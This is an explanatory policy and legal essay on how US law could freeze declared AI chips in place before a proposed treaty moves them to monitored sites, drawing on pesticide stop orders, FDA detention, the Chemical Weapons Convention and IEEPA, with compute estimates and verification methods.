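# Freezing declared AI chips in place before they are removed: legal powers, hearings and compensation

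## The interval between declaring AI chips and moving them

A standstill order for AI chips temporarily bars the owner of listed chips from using, selling, moving or altering them until the government collects or releases them. AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run systems such as ChatGPT. Some proposed treaties on advanced AI would require states to declare their large groups of these chips and then move them to facilities that inspectors can monitor. No such treaty is in force, and no court has ruled on a freeze of this kind, so its legal basis in the United States must be inferred from statutes and cases about other kinds of property.

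Here, a declaration is an owner's or a state's report of which chips it holds, where they are and how they are connected. Removal means taking the chips from the owner's site to a monitored facility or to be destroyed. Days or months pass between the two, during which the owner still has the chips and knows they will be removed.

### Why anyone would move the chips

The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. MIRI published the draft in November 2025, according to its *Summary*, and its researchers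 have revised it since.

The draft controls AI development mainly by limiting computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A training run, the process that produces or improves an AI model, would be illegal above 10^24 FLOP and would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits do little unless inspectors know what the chips are doing, and with present hardware they have to be near the chips to know. Owners can decline to install firmware that reports a chip's location. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring devices inside the chip would take two to five years to develop. They conclude that gathering the chips in declared buildings is the only feasible option for now, short of destroying them. Gathered chips are also easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement.

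Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could mostly stay where they are, in private hands, once they had cameras, tamper-evident devices and guards. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to be moved. Their owners would keep title and use the chips remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not regard as "overly onerous", since cloud customers already work that way. A standstill order would therefore affect a large operator mainly by stopping it from using its chips, while a university laboratory with a small cluster would also have to wait for its chips to be moved.

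### What Article V requires, and by when

Article V, on consolidation, applies to covered clusters. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) at 16-bit precision, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 processor. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips form one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify, but two do not because they total exactly 16 H100-equivalents.

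Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, partly to spare hobbyists and partly because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The memory threshold guards against training spread over many small sets of chips. Another version of the text, in *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory threshold and rates the H100 at 990 TFLOP/s. The difference in the rating is trivial, but the missing memory threshold matters because an owner of memory-heavy chips could be covered by one version and not the other.

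Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must locate and inventory its covered clusters and consolidate them in facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate the draft would create. By the same deadline, it must file a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. A state could therefore comply by filing its first register on the day the last chips arrive at the declared facilities. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

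In practice owners would declare much earlier. Under an appendix to the draft, everyone with a covered cluster reports it to the domestic authorities on Day 1. Clusters below 1,000 chips are still being relocated at Day 100, and the search for the smallest clusters, of 16 to 100 chips, runs for two years. An owner of fifty chips might therefore declare them on Day 1 and still have them in the server room a year later. This timeline does not fit Article V's 120 days, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

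Article V also requires a state to give the Technical Body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, domestic or international, and the transfer may not proceed without the Body's approval. Emergencies are an exception. Read literally, the rule stops all ordinary movement for the first two weeks of the agreement, because notice of an earlier move would have had to go out before the agreement began. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working ones until the Technical Body has certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise write off chips and repair them later. Nobody may salvage or resell components from these chips without authorisation.

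### What the draft leaves open for 120 days

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24, with no grace period. The limit is 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement. A state that discovers a run above these limits must report and halt it. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the facility. Runs below 10^22 need no approval.

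The most dangerous use of the chips is thus unlawful from the first day. But the draft imposes no general duty to switch the chips off, or even to leave them idle, before they are moved. Article VI covers factories and sales. Production must halt wherever inspectors cannot track the output, but chips already in a data centre may keep running. Article VII requires hardware to be powered off, but only "in cases where" the Technical Body assesses that current verification methods cannot give sufficient assurance against prohibited use.

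A determined Technical Body might stretch that clause on Day 1 by finding that it cannot verify anything about chips it has not yet seen. Scher and colleagues come close to this in their notes on Article VII, which say that verification would probably need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology matures. But no provision obliges the Body to make such a finding. The clause also requires continual checks that the hardware stays off, which inspectors can hardly carry out when they don't know where it is.

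For up to 120 days, an owner could lawfully keep serving customers with existing models, run any non-AI workload, and train small models without oversight. Article VII's continuous verification applies at declared clusters, so no inspector has to be present at a cluster until the state declares it.

### Ten thousand H100s

Take a company with 10,000 H100s in one data centre, roughly $310 million worth at the mid-2025 price. Suppose that they run at 50 percent of their theoretical peak, a rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Together they perform

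10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second.

The chips reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 56 hours and the 10^23 limit for older models in under six. Over 120 days they perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for about fifty consecutive runs at the 10^24 limit, or for a single run ten times as large as the one that trained gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Scher and colleagues put that model's training run at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate cited by MIRI says that, as of 2025, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

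In a table in the draft, the same cluster reaches the limit in 1.2 days. The difference comes from numerical precision, as the table's figures match 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Choosing 8-bit arithmetic would only save the owner time, because the draft counts operations in whichever format gives the higher total.

Shorter deadlines help less than one might expect. Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative in which states declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and progressively smaller ones after that. They say that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips. Another drawback is that a cluster just over the 10,000 line would have until day 40, enough time for 17 runs at the limit. Even a ten-day deadline would leave time for four.

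The appendix has a tighter timetable, whose dates follow a pattern:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (8-bit) | Registration due |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, registration comes at about the time a cluster could finish one prohibited run started when the agreement began. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves little margin, and none for a run that was already half done or for one at the 10^23 limit, which takes a tenth of the time. The appendix also has officials at the major data centres on Day 1, to begin monitoring and to keep chips from leaving. If they could reach every cluster above 10,000 that day, the company in the example would have little chance to train anything.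 States are supposed to prepare for this beforehand, but it is still a lot to ask of an inspectorate on its first day.

### What else an owner could do

Finishing a training run matters more than its place in a list of violations suggests, because the trained model is a file that the owner can copy elsewhere. Removing the chips afterwards does not delete the copy.

A sale is only slightly easier to reverse. Article VI forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips that the Technical Body has not authorised, but it presumes approval for deals within and between member states. Authorities that later came to remove the chips might find a new owner who did not know about the declaration. Exports to countries outside the agreement carry a presumption of denial, so an owner determined to export chips would probably have to smuggle them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought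 between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

Splitting a cluster takes less effort. In the three-server example above, the owner need only move one server to another building and keep the link between the buildings slow, and neither part exceeds the threshold. Ten thousand H100s could be split into 625 sets of 16, each outside the definition. Article V prohibits states from disaggregating or reassigning chips to evade the rule, but a violation depends on purpose, so it would be hard to catch a firm with a plausible business reason for spreading out its servers.

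The ban on salvage covers chips that are broken, surplus or out of service. It is unclear whether the ban also covers removing network cards from a working server. But the register must list the connections, so an inspector who arrived after registration could compare the server with its entry.

All of this has two weaknesses. First, the duties fall on states, so an American company would have no duties of its own until domestic law imposed them. Second, until the chips are listed, nobody can show that any have gone missing.

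### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, closed the same gap by expressly requiring states to keep declared weapons in place. For stockpiles, *Article IV*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, requires a state to give inspectors access immediately after declaring its weapons. From then on, the state may not remove any of them except to a destruction facility. The verification annex is stricter about timing. Under the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, a state must secure its storage sites and prevent movement out of them by the time it submits the declaration. Routine maintenance may continue under monitoring, but it may not include replacing the chemical agent or the munition bodies, or modifying parts.

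The order for factories is blunter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article V*, a copy of the Convention's article on production sites, requires states to "cease immediately all activity" there except what closure requires, and to complete the closure within 90 days. Under the OPCW's *Part V*, closure includes disconnecting the production equipment, fitting devices that block heating, cooling and electric power to it, and cutting road and rail access for heavy transport. International inspectors make their first visit between day 90 and day 120. The drafters evidently thought the duty to stop was worth having even though, for about three months, it rested on the state's own word.

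In their notes on precedent for Article V, Scher and colleagues cite the Convention for its declarations and inspections. They do not mention its ban on movement or its immediate stop, which bear most directly on the interval.

The analogy is limited because nerve agent has no customers, whereas the draft would let AI chips go on running existing models, so a total stop would deprive the public of a service in a way that the freeze on shells did not. The other difference, and the larger one for American law, is that most of the frozen weapons were government property, and a government that orders its own army to leave its shells in place owes nobody a hearing or compensation. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held 95 percent of the total, according to IDSA (2021), an Indian defence research institute. NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention,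 gives that total as 72,304 metric tonnes, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that the last of it was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. A state can possess munitions without holding legal title to them, but that will seldom have been the case here. Some private firms were involved, since the Convention covers weapons and production sites anywhere under a state's jurisdiction, and the declaration of a production site must name its owners and every company that has operated it since 1946.

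### Private owners and the Fifth Amendment

Most data centres are private commercial facilities, so in the United States the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution applies. Its guarantee of due process bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which ordinarily means notice and a chance to be heard. A taking is government action that the amendment treats as acquiring private property for public use. The government must pay the owner just compensation for a taking, normally the property's fair market value.

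Scher and colleagues suggest, in a single sentence, that consolidation in the United States might use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They also propose that governments buy chips from willing owners, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips but keep ownership of them. These suggestions concern where the chips end up. The wait beforehand also causes owners a loss, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If a chip's working life is assumed to be four years, 120 idle days use up about 8 percent of it, and the owner does not get that time back when the order ends, whether or not the chips are ever moved.

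## What a standstill order would forbid and require

Federal agencies already freeze private goods in place while they decide what to do with them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this to pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to food, drugs and medical devices, and the Department of Agriculture to meat. Congress did not write these powers for AI chips, but together they contain most of the commands a standstill order would need, in wording that Congress could borrow.

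### No sale, use or removal

Pesticide law comes closest to a standstill order. Under section 136k of the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, EPA may send a "stop sale, use, or removal" order to anyone who owns, controls or has custody of a pesticide. Once that person receives the order, nobody may sell, use or remove the product except as the order permits. EPA does not have to go to court first. It needs only reason to believe, based on an inspection or tests, that the product violates the pesticide statute or that someone has sold it or intends to sell it in violation. EPA may also issue an order after suspending a product's registration (the licence a seller normally needs) or cancelling it by a final order.

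EPA's *Stop Sale, Use, or Removal Order issued to Earth Science Laboratories, Inc* is fairly typical. Inspectors visited the company's Nebraska plant in October 2015 and found that the labels on its algae-killing products did not match the text EPA had approved. On 4 December EPA ordered the company to stop selling, using or moving three brands, wherever the stock was. The company needed written approval even to move stock for disposal. The order would last until EPA revoked or changed it in writing. EPA changed it three times by mid-May, letting the company move and sell stock that carried specified labels. A more recent order, EPA's *Stop Sale, Use, or Removal Order and Agreement on Consent* (2026), names the landscaping supplier SiteOne and came with a settlement.

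EPA officials like stop orders because they are quick. According to EPA's *FIFRA Enforcement Response Policy* (2009), the agency can issue one under the pesticide statute (FIFRA) without filing a lawsuit or taking custody of the goods. EPA can also word the order to cover stock that reaches the recipient later, and a chip order with the same wording would cover servers still in transit when it was issued. EPA's policy is to consider seizure if the recipient disobeys or seems likely to, or if a product is too hazardous to leave where it is. A chip regime could follow the same sequence with removal in place of seizure, but removal would normally follow the order.

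EPA's usual trigger, a suspected violation, suits chips poorly, because an owner who has truthfully declared its chips has violated nothing. A suspended registration is a better parallel, because the problem is the product itself. In August 2024 EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) stopped the sale, distribution and use of the weedkiller DCPA for as long as it would take to cancel its registrations. The order took effect at once, without a prior hearing, and covered existing stocks, according to Mondaq's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. A standstill order would do much the same, but EPA had a registration to suspend, and nobody needs a federal licence to own an H100. A chip statute would therefore have to make the declaration itself the trigger, or an official's listing of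 the chips if the owner failed to declare them.

Penalties would also need rethinking. Breaking a stop order is itself an offence under the U.S. Code. The statutory maximum for a company is $5,000 per offence, before adjustments for inflation, and a producer who knowingly breaks the law risks a fine of up to $50,000, a year in prison, or both. An H100 cost about $31,000 in mid-2025, so a $5,000 fine would hardly deter the owner of ten thousand of them unless each chip or each day counted as a separate offence. The prison term might be a stronger deterrent.

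Section 136k also does not mention alteration, which the FDA's orders do cover. An owner could comply with all three of the section's prohibitions and still swap network cards, install new firmware or rewire a server room so that it no longer matched the declaration.

### Tags and a time limit

The FDA's version is administrative detention, which covers medical devices, tobacco products and drugs under 21 U.S.C. 334(g), and food under 334(h). An officer needs only reason to believe that the product is adulterated or misbranded, as FDA (2013) explained when it proposed rules for drugs. Food used to be harder to detain. FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004) required credible evidence of a threat of serious harm or death, and approval from the agency's district director or someone more senior.

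Under *How long may FDA detain an article of food?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency may hold food for up to 20 calendar days, plus 10 more if officials need them to start a seizure or injunction case. The detention cannot exceed 30 days in total, and an official may end it sooner. Devices have the same limits. According to an FDA manual, an official who extends a device's detention from 20 to 30 days must issue another order and attach new tags.

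The Code of Federal Regulations' *What labeling or marking requirements apply to a detained article of food?* requires the tag on detained food to show the order's number, date, hour and duration, and the name of the officer who issued it. The tag must also warn that nobody may consume, move, alter or tamper with the food without written permission, and that breaking the order or removing the tag can lead to a fine or prison. Poultry inspectors follow an even simpler procedure under the same code's *Method of detention; form of detention tag*, detaining a carcass by attaching a "U.S. Detained" tag to it.

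Inspectors could tag each rack with the serial numbers of the chips inside. A night-shift technician may never see an order addressed to the chief executive, but would see the tag before opening the rack.

The FDA's rules on where detained food is kept would apply to chips almost word for word. The owner must hold the food in the place and under the conditions that the order specifies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), if the FDA wants the food moved to a secure facility, it stays under detention before, during and after the move, and the tags travel with it. The owner cannot take delivery of the food by posting a bond. A standstill order with the same terms would leave no gap between the freeze and the removal of the chips. The ban on bonds matters because a bond protects the government against losing the value of the goods, but the danger with chips is what someone computes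 on them.

The time limit is harder to copy. The 30 days give the government time to prepare a court case against the goods under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. According to an FDA manual, detention keeps food out of commerce while the agency considers what to do. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for consolidation, four times as long. A chip statute could set a different limit but still tie the order to a next step, as the FDA's does. The order would lapse on a fixed date unless the government had begun removal or had renewed the order in writing, with reasons. An open-ended order, like the one for pesticides, is easier to administer but gives the agency little reason to hurry.

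If the FDA decides to seize perishable food, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What expedited procedures apply when FDA initiates a seizure action* gives it 4 calendar days from the detention order to send its recommendation to the Department of Justice, barring extenuating circumstances. Chips lose value more slowly than perishable food, but 30 idle days still use up about 2 percent of a four-year working life, which is a reason to give priority to owners whose chips are switched off.

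### Records

Inspectors who arrive after the declaration need records of what the chips did before the inspection. The Commerce Department's Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations offer a model. Companies that file declarations under these rules must keep the supporting documents for five years, and a plant open to inspection must have them available on site or electronically. Once an agency has requested a record, the company may not destroy it without written permission.

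Pesticide companies keep records of their shipments for two years. *Responding to Stop Sale Orders*, a 2015 guide from the law firm Wiley, warns that these records will almost certainly reveal any shipment made after a company receives an order. It adds that several companies have made such shipments because they did not put an effective hold on their stock in time.

The useful records for chips are invoices, serial numbers, network diagrams, power readings and logs from the software that assigns jobs to the chips. Job logs matter most on the first day because they show whether a training run was under way and how much computation it had used. Many operators automatically delete logs after a few weeks to save space. The order would have to suspend that deletion from the moment the chips are declared, and owners would need to know this in advance.

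Logs can also expose customers' business. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, which auditors would later compare with what they found on site. A standstill order could require such reports first and let inspectors open the full logs only where the reports didn't match the on-site findings.

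### Seals, meters and idle chips

A seal is a tamper-evident device that shows whether anyone has opened, connected or moved the equipment under it. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, always alongside other checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material under the nonproliferation treaties. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly check these reports by measuring material, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping them under surveillance. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything again on their next visit. Chips should be easier to account for than nuclear material, much of which is powder or liquid, because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

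Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. A weaker predecessor, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a weapon despite inspections. A standstill order that relied on seals on declared chips would likewise miss any chips left out of the declaration.

In a data centre, inspectors could seal the circuit breaker that feeds a rack, the rack's door and its network ports. Chemical weapons inspectors' closure measures similarly block power to production equipment. A seal only reveals a violation after it has happened. Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run at the 10^24 limit in about 28 hours using 8-bit arithmetic, so an inspector who checked the seals weekly might find a broken one several days after the owner had copied the finished model elsewhere. Large sites would need seals or meters that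 report remotely.

Power meters are the cheapest of these, and their usefulness depends on what the order allows. If most of the hall may keep working, a meter for the whole building cannot pick out a small cluster that should be idle. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so sixteen draw up to 11 kilowatts, which is 0.16 percent of the 7 megawatts that ten thousand can draw. If the whole hall must be shut down, a meter on each rack circuit should read zero, and any higher reading is suspicious. Meters cannot distinguish training from other work, since both use a great deal of power.

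Chips that are on but idle need a different test. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be running an undeclared job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which should reassure owners with trade secrets.

Random checks catch even small violations quickly. Suppose that an owner secretly uses 160 of 10,000 chips. One round of 100 challenges hits at least one of them with probability

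1 − (1 − 0.016)^100 ≈ 0.80,

and a round of 300 with a probability above 0.99. This assumes that a busy chip cannot pause its job, answer and carry on. The deadline for an answer therefore has to be shorter than the time a chip needs to set its work aside, and the challenge has to occupy most of the chip. It also assumes that the auditor knows which physical chip answered. Otherwise an owner could have idle chips answer for busy ones.

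Secure devices inside the chips could automate such checks, but they are still years away, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues adopt. An order issued soon would have to rely on inventories, seals and meters, supplemented by remote challenges where the hardware supports them.

### Three strengths of freeze

A standstill order could forbid only transfers, could also limit what the chips may run, or could switch them off.

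| Freeze | Evasion it stops | How inspectors check it | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ban | Sale, smuggling and moving servers to split a cluster | Serial numbers against the register; tags and seals on racks | Low: services continue, but the owner cannot sell or relocate |
| Workload limit | The same, plus new training, if inspectors can recognise it | Job logs, cut or capped network links, spot checks | Moderate: customers keep existing models, developers stop training |
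| Power-down | The same, plus any computation on the declared chips | Sealed breakers, a meter on each rack | High: every service on the chips stops |

A transfer ban is meant to stop the owner from hiding chips. It is the easiest of these restrictions to enforce, because an inspector with a scanner and a list can check a room of servers in a day or so. But it doesn't stop the owner from finishing a training run by the end of the week.

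The workload limit follows the purpose of the MIRI draft most closely, since Scher and colleagues want existing models to stay available. The limit's weakness is that inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), and diverting a fairly small share of the computing power is enough to break the rules. An owner who secretly used 5 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster for training, while the rest served customers, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days in 8-bit arithmetic, and the 10^23 limit for older models in just over two days. Inspectors could detect this from logs only if the logs were accurate.

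Cutting the links between servers makes cheating much harder. A single server with eight H100s, working alone in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, needs

10^23 ÷ (8 × 989 × 10^12 × 2 × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 146 days, to reach the lower limit. That is longer than the draft's 120 days. The server would still need an internet connection for its customers, and the owner might try to train across many servers over those connections. A cap on speed would get in the way. The 16-bit parameters of a model with 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and at 10 megabits per second a server needs 44 hours to send them once. Text for customers needs far less. Training methods that compress their updates and exchange them rarely would weaken the cap, so inspectors might have to combine it with random checks.

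Isolation would also limit which models operators could run. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, does not fit at 8 bits per parameter, so its operator would have to compress it further or stop offering it. Some newer equipment cannot be isolated in this way without taking it apart. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which the draft lists as a covered cluster by itself, joins 72 chips in one rack with the computing capacity of roughly 180 H100s. Such a rack could reach 10^23 operations in about a week, however few cables led out of it, so its owner would have to switch most of the chips off.

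Requiring the chips to be powered down is easy to verify, but complying is expensive. If the chips last four years and lose value evenly, the company with $310 million worth of H100s would lose about $25 million of their value over 120 idle days. It would also lose revenue while still paying rent, staff and interest. Customers would lose whatever they were running on the chips, and few of them will have had anything to do with AI training.

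### Who must be bound, and who must be told

Often one company owns the chips, another runs the building, a third rents the computing time and a bank has a claim on the hardware, so an order that applied only to the owner might do little to keep the chips in place.

Pesticide law avoids this problem by letting EPA address whoever owns, controls or has custody of the product. EPA has used that language broadly. In its *Amended Stop Sale, Use, or Removal Order Issued to eBay Inc*, it ordered the online marketplace to stop selling unregistered and mislabelled pesticides. A chip order to a cloud company could rely on the same wording, which would fit better than it did for eBay because the cloud company often has the servers in its own building.

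After the owner, the data-centre operator is the most useful recipient of the order. It controls the doors and the power supply, so it can carry out a freeze within minutes, even if it owns none of the chips. The order should bar the owner from suing the operator for obeying.

A cloud tenant has no chips to declare but may be the one doing the training. Section 136k's ban on sale and use applies to everyone after receipt of the order, but it is unclear how far it binds someone who never heard of the order. A chip statute should require the operator to suspend the forbidden jobs and notify every tenant, and should bind each tenant once it gets the notice. Tenants also need to know how to recover their files.

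The freeze must bind secured lenders. Cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars against their chips, and a lender can normally repossess collateral and sell it after a default. A power-down could itself cause the default by cutting off the borrower's revenue, and a lender not bound by the freeze could then lawfully remove the chips. In return, the order should state that it leaves title and liens as they were. Officials could find most lenders in the public filings that creditors use to register their claims.

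Meat inspection has a workable procedure for notifying everyone concerned. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) provides for notice to the owner or the owner's agent, the person with custody, and other authorities with jurisdiction over the meat. For poultry, the Code gives inspectors 48 hours to inform the other authorities, by telephone if necessary, with written confirmation to follow. For a data centre, the equivalents of those authorities might be state regulators and the electricity utility.

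In device cases, the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who appeals a detention to state an ownership or proprietary interest, and to document it if the devices are at somebody else's site. If owners attached their leases and loan agreements to the declaration, officials would know from the start whom to notify.

Officials would have to serve a standstill order electronically and at the site on the same day. EPA typically sends stop orders by certified mail to a senior executive, and *Responding to Stop Sale Orders* says delays are remarkably frequent because whoever screens the mail does not recognise the order. Such delays matter more for chips than for weedkiller, because a large cluster could finish a prohibited run while the letter sat in a mailroom over a weekend.

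### Exemptions

Even a strict order needs exceptions, and the owner could abuse any of them. Two provisions in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues could serve as models. Article IV lets the inspectorate authorise training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Article V allows emergency transfers without prior notice, provided that the state reports them as soon as practicable and inspectors then verify them. The draft does not include a freeze, so neither provision covers keeping a service running during one.

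*Medical and safety-critical services.* A hospital may use an AI model to read scans, or an emergency service may use one to route calls. These services rarely need thousands of chips. The order could require the operator to move critical jobs to a small set of servers, isolated as described above, and freeze the rest, instead of exempting a whole cluster because one tenant is a hospital. The operator would have to name each service and the number of chips it needs. Some services could move to a declared data centre that inspectors already monitor, which would be faster than arguing over whether they are essential.

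The draft's definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. An order to switch off all "AI hardware" would therefore also stop the cooling pumps, which could damage liquid-cooled servers and leave storage machines in the same hall without cooling. The order should name the chips and exclude the building's systems, including cooling and fire protection. Putting the chips on separate circuits from those systems would also make the chips' meters easier to read.

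A standstill order could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on maintenance. Technicians could fix leaks and failing fans, but would need permission to replace a chip or a network card. A failed chip would stay on site with its tag, because the draft still counts it as working.

*Data retrieval.* Customers' files mostly sit on ordinary storage servers, which can run while the AI chips are off. Customers could download their own data, with a log kept of what left the building. Model files are harder to handle, because a company has a right to its existing models, but the order exists to stop it from training new ones. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each model file on the first day and allow only files with a recorded fingerprint to be copied. This would take a while at a large cloud provider, and the method might fail if files are encrypted.

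*Emergency moves.* If a building floods, staff should carry out the servers first and report the move by telephone afterwards. The tags go with the servers, and inspectors compare serial numbers at the new location, as they would for an emergency transfer under the draft.

The pesticide practice of requiring written permission should be enough for everything else. According to the *Responding to Stop Sale Orders* guide, a company that wants to move frozen stock writes to EPA with the purpose of the move, the quantities, their current locations and the destination. It must then wait for a letter or an amended order before moving any stock. Companies' first instinct is to recall the product from their distributors, but doing so without permission is a violation. Chip owners might also want to gather their chips in one place, and officials would need to warn them against doing so without permission.

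### The case for switching everything off

Inspectors can verify a power-down without understanding any software, by checking that the breaker is open and sealed. Any weaker freeze requires them to judge what a program is doing on hardware that they have only just seen and that the owner knows far better. Officials can trace a moved server and fine the owner, but nobody can recall a trained model once copies are abroad. If the treaty's proponents are right about the danger, a single undetected training run in the first weeks could defeat the purpose of everything that follows.

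A complete shutdown would also be more convincing to other states, especially if each side expects the other to rush to train one last model before the inspectors settle in. Scher and colleagues design their agreement for governments that do not trust each other, and a Chinese inspector who found an American data centre running would have to take it largely on faith that the work was permitted. A complete stop during a waiting period also has domestic precedent. EPA did not let farmers keep using DCPA while it worked through the cancellation, because it judged that the wait itself would do harm.

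The cost is real but temporary, and a government can compensate for lost revenue. On this view, an exemption for "existing workloads" would encourage operators to describe every workload as existing.

### The case for the lightest freeze that works

A power-down conflicts with the treaty's aim of stopping new dangerous models while keeping the present ones in use. It takes away the present ones first, from hospitals and small firms among others, before anyone has shown that the particular cluster is dangerous. Many clusters are not, at least in the time available. At the speeds in the draft's table, a cluster of 50 H100s needs about 234 days for a run at the 10^24 limit, so it could not finish one in 120 days even if it stayed on. It could reach the 10^23 limit for older models in about 23 days, but unplugging the cables between its servers would prevent that.

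A harsh order can also reduce compliance. When EPA cancelled dicamba weedkillers in 2020, it considered sending stop orders to everyone who held some. According to Ag Proud's *U.S. EPA allows use of dicamba products by July 31, 2020*, EPA decided against it because tracking the stocks would be "burdensome, inaccurate and impractical" and farmers who had invested heavily in them might not cooperate. It let them use what they had until the end of July. Tracking is less of a problem for chips, at least in large clusters, which have few owners and are hard to hide. Cooperation is more of a problem, because the investments are larger and the scheme starts with owners declaring their chips honestly. Some owners will not declare their chips if it means losing them for months while undeclared chips keep earning.

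This argument is persuasive for small clusters. For large ones, it depends on inspectors being able to enforce a workload limit, which they cannot do on the first day. EPA's pesticide orders offer a possible model, in which the agency starts with a complete stop and relaxes it in writing as the company fixes the problem. An order for a 10,000-chip site could begin with a power-down, and inspectors could restore service server by server as they recorded serial numbers, cut links and capped connections. A site with 50 chips could go straight to isolated servers and a transfer ban. If there are too few inspectors to visit promptly, a power-down meant to last days will last months, and the owner will have no way to hurry them unless the statute sets a deadline for the first visit and eases the order when officials miss that deadline.

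## Whether existing emergency and trade powers are enough

Congress has never passed a statute on freezing AI chips, but it has given presidents several broad emergency powers over property. One position is that these powers are enough, and that a president could sign an order citing all of them and freeze most of the country's chips the same day. The opposing position is that each of these powers has a limit that excludes an American company's chips in an American building, so Congress would have to pass a new statute.

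Existing law would be faster to use, because Congress rarely passes anything in the day or two that a large cluster needs for a prohibited training run. But the closest published analysis, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* by the legal research institute LawAI, supports the case for new legislation. It surveys the laws that might let the government track and license AI hardware and models, and concludes that they could not support a complete system. Those laws might still be enough for a standstill order, which covers only hardware and lasts only months.

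### Blocking property during an investigation

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Section 1702 of Title 50 then lets the president regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, including its use, transfer and transportation. The Treasury usually exercises this power through a blocking order, which forbids dealings in the property but leaves title with the owner. For the chips it covered, a blocking order could forbid nearly everything a standstill order would.

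In 2001 Congress added the power to block property "during the pendency of an investigation", which lets the Treasury freeze assets before it builds its case. The Act sets no deadline for the investigation. In December 2001 the Treasury blocked the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity in Illinois, and formally designated it as a supporter of terrorism about ten months later. Officials could similarly block a data centre's chips on the day of the declaration and then find out who really owned, financed and rented them.

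IEEPA also has some of the supporting provisions a chip order would need. The president can require people to keep records of the dealings he regulates and to give information about them under oath. Anyone who complies in good faith is immune from lawsuits, which would protect a data-centre operator that cut off its customers. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, a far stronger deterrent than the penalties in pesticide law.

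The difficulty is the requirement of a foreign interest. Chips that belong to a Chinese company's American subsidiary would almost certainly meet it, but a university that bought fifty H100s with grant money may have no foreign connection. Most large operators fall between the two, with some foreign customers, lenders or shareholders.

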